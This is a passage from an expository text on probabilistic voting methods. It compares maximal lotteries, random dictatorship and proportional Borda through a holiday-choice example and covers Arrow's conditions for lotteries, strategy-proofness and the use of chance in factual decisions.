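When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. If the third individual moves c to the bottom, a beats both b and c, and its chance under the maximal lottery rises from 0.50 to 1. Under random dictatorship, a's chance is then 0.65 and b's is 0.35. Proportional Borda gives c a chance of 0.12, even though everyone ranks b above c.

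The maximal lottery does not use the degrees as chances of being chosen. If only a and b are available, it selects a with certainty, although P(a over b) is 0.65. Adding c raises b's chance from 0 to 0.20, which could not happen if the chances came from a distribution over rankings. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives a similar case with three equal voters, in which adding a third alternative raises the chance of the two-way loser from 0 to 1/3.

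Brandt sets out the case for each approach when there are two alternatives. Always choosing a would satisfy 65 per cent of the weight. If a wins with probability 0.65 and b with 0.35, the average share satisfied is only 0.65² + 0.35² ≈ 0.55. But a minority of 35 per cent that loses every vote may find it fairer to win 35 per cent of the time. The drawback is that the group sometimes gets a result that most of its members oppose.

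### Adding a second mountain resort

The three lotteries also differ when someone adds a close variant of an existing alternative. Suppose the mountains have two resorts, b₁ and b₂, which everyone ranks next to each other. The first and third friends prefer b₁, and the second prefers b₂. Under proportional Borda, the chance of going to the mountains rises from 37 to 53 per cent. Someone who wanted a mountain holiday could therefore raise that chance by listing more resorts.

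Under random dictatorship, the mountains' chance stays at 35 per cent, but all of it goes to b₂. Only the second friend ranks the mountains first, so the other two have no say in the choice of resort, although they hold 65 per cent of the weight and prefer b₁. The maximal lottery keeps the mountains' chance at 20 per cent and gives all of it to b₁.

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, use this idea to single out maximal lotteries. Their first condition is that choosing the kind of holiday and then the resort, using the same method each time, should give the same chances as choosing among all the options at once. The second is that a lottery acceptable to two separate groups should also be acceptable when they merge. When voters have equal weight and the supply of possible alternatives is unlimited, maximal lotteries are the only method that satisfies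 both conditions and a few milder ones. Random dictatorship satisfies the second condition but not the first.

### Arrow's conditions for lotteries

Arrow wrote in 1951 that a broader idea of rationality that included probabilities might resolve his paradox. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) follow up this suggestion by having people and groups compare lotteries over the alternatives as well as the alternatives themselves.

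They keep Arrow's independence and Pareto conditions but do not require the comparisons to be transitive. Instead, they require continuity, so that a tiny change in a lottery never reverses a strict preference, and convexity, so that a mixture of two lotteries that are both better than a third is also better than the third. These two properties are enough to guarantee that some lottery is at least as good as every other. (Brandl and Brandt also assume a technical symmetry condition.)

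Their first result is about how individuals compare lotteries. If there are at least four alternatives, the method treats everyone alike, and people may rank the alternatives in any order, Arrow's conditions can hold only if everyone compares lotteries in a particular way. Each person must prefer the lottery that is more likely to give the better outcome when one draws from both. The second result is that if people compare lotteries this way and there are at least five alternatives, the only possible methods for the group add up the individuals' pairwise comparisons, with a positive weight for each person.

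This leads back to linear pooling. To compare two lotteries, the group draws an alternative from each, draws an individual according to the weights, and asks which of the two alternatives that individual prefers. The group prefers the lottery whose alternative is more likely to be preferred, which it can calculate from the table of collective degrees alone. For example, a coin toss between a and b has an average margin over c of (0.50 − 0.20)/2 = 0.15, so the group prefers the coin toss to c. The group's best lottery is the maximal lottery.

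Brandl and Brandt apply the method to a public budget, where the probabilities become shares of the money. A hundred delegates rank four budget proposals, A, B, C and D. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. The best compromise puts 1/6 of the weight on A, 1/6 on B, 2/3 on C and none on D. If A, B and C allocate 40, 30 and 20 per cent to education, the compromise allocates 25 per cent to it.

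The weak point is the theory of individual preference. Someone who ranks a, b, c has to be indifferent between b and a coin toss between a and c, even if they like b almost as much as a. Their preferences can also be cyclic. Suppose someone ranks a, b, c, d and compares three lotteries: c for certain; a with probability 2/5 and otherwise d; and b with probability 3/5 and otherwise d. The first beats the second with probability 0.60. The second beats the third with probability 0.40 and loses with probability 0.36. The third beats the first with probability 0.60.

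Brandl and Brandt reply that rational choice does not require transitivity, and they cite experiments in which people compare lotteries this way. Their reply will not persuade economists who assume expected utility. Brandl and Brandt show that, under that assumption, a method can satisfy Arrow's conditions and treat people alike only if everyone sorts the alternatives into at most two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. This excludes anyone who ranks three alternatives first, second and third.

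### Would people report honestly?

Suppose an individual cares only about the table and wants every collective degree in it to be as close as possible to his or her own 0 or 1. In the running example, the third individual ranks c above a, and reporting this adds 0.25 to P(c over a). Reporting the opposite would remove that 0.25, and no false report could raise the degree further. The same holds for every pair, so the honest ranking is the best report for all pairs at once. As an earlier section noted, Dietrich and List's theorem about manipulating pooled probabilities does not apply to people who submit only rankings.

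This protection ends when people care about what the group does with the table. If the friends choose the Borda winner, they go to b, which the third individual ranks last. By reporting a, c, b instead of c, a, b, that person raises a's score from 1.05 to 1.30, above b's 1.10. The false report moves P(c over a) from 0.60 to 0.35, away from what the person thinks, but the friends now go to a, which the person prefers to b.

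Pooled probabilities are also open to manipulation when they guide a decision. In *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024), a society averages its members' reported beliefs and invests public money based on the average. Even though everyone has the same tastes and attitude to risk, people gain by exaggerating, because each wants the investment to reflect their own beliefs.

In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied which methods of turning rankings into chances give people no reason to misreport. He called a method strategy-proof if no one can raise their expected utility by reporting a false ranking, whatever the others report and however strongly the person prefers one alternative to the next. He proved that every strategy-proof method is a lottery over simpler methods, each of which either depends on only one person's ballot or can choose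 only between two fixed alternatives.

A further condition is that an alternative has no chance of winning if everyone prefers some other alternative to it. Methods restricted to two fixed alternatives break this condition whenever everyone prefers a third alternative to both. With three or more alternatives, only random dictatorship with fixed weights remains, a result that Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein. People report honestly under random dictatorship because a ballot matters only if the group draws it, and then its owner's stated first choice wins.

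Proportional Borda is also strategy-proof, because an individual's ballot matters only when it decides between two alternatives that the group has already drawn. It avoids Gibbard's conclusion by giving a chance to alternatives that everyone rejects. The maximal lottery is not strategy-proof. In the running example, the second individual ranks b, c, a and faces a 50 per cent chance of a. Reporting c, b, a instead makes c the Condorcet winner, so c wins for certain. The second individual gains from this if c is worth more than about 0.29 to them, on a scale where b is worth 1 and a is worth 0.

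Gibbard considered random dictatorship unattractive, so he saw his theorem as bad news. Suppose two people have equal weights, one ranks a, b, c and the other ranks c, b, a, and b is worth 0.9 to each on a scale from 0 to 1. Random dictatorship never chooses b and gives each person an expected value of 0.5. Gibbard proved that if a strategy-proof method must also avoid lotteries that everyone would exchange for another, one person must have all the weight.

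*Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) considers a milder standard of honesty, under which a false report succeeds only if it raises expected utility for every set of utilities that fits the person's ranking. The second individual's false report would then not succeed, because it gives up a 20 per cent chance of b. The paper describes a large class of methods that meet this standard, including one that Postlewaite and Schmeidler considered in 1986, which chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives every alternative the same chance. But once there are enough alternatives and voters, no method that uses only the pairwise table and treats all alternatives alike can meet even this standard without sometimes choosing an alternative that everyone ranks below another.

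Assuming that people compare lotteries as Brandl and Brandt describe does not help much either. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, prove that with four or more alternatives, any method that always chooses a Condorcet winner sometimes lets such people gain by lying. For three alternatives, they construct a method that always chooses a Condorcet winner and never lets them gain by lying.

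### Drawing lots about facts

Choosing by chance is harder to defend when the alternatives have a correct order. Suppose a hospital's degree of belief that a is the better of two drugs is 0.65, and this estimate is accurate. If the hospital always chooses a, it is right with probability 0.65, but if it chooses a with chance 0.65 and the other drug otherwise, that probability falls to 0.65² + 0.35² ≈ 0.55. The lottery gives some patients the drug that is probably worse, without giving the hospital any new information.

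The loss can be much larger when the collective degree understates the evidence. In the earlier example of independent judges who vote 20 to 10, the favoured alternative is almost certainly better, but random dictatorship still chooses the other one a third of the time.

In the previous section's example of 20 voters who judge each pair correctly 60 per cent of the time, a, b and c had probabilities of 0.62, 0.32 and 0.06 of being best. Always choosing a therefore selects the best alternative with probability 0.62. The maximal lottery does so with probability 0.39, random dictatorship with 0.38 and proportional Borda with 0.35. The maximal lottery is also more likely to choose c than b, although c is much less likely to be best.

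Honest reporting is a weak argument for random dictatorship here. Judges who only want the best proposal to win have little reason to lie under a rule that uses their rankings well. A judge who wants to help a friend can do so more easily under random dictatorship, because on a panel of seven with equal weights, that judge has a one in seven chance of deciding alone.

The objection has less force for the three friends, because their choice has no correct answer. Brandt thinks that drawing lots would be controversial for electing a political leader but natural for choosing a restaurant, and that it matters how often the group decides. Friends who travel together every year can expect the luck to even out, and they could also divide one long holiday in proportion to the chances. Even a funding agency loses little by drawing lots between two proposals it can barely tell apart. If its degree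 of belief that one is better is 0.51, always choosing that one is right 51 per cent of the time, and drawing lots is right about 50 per cent of the time.
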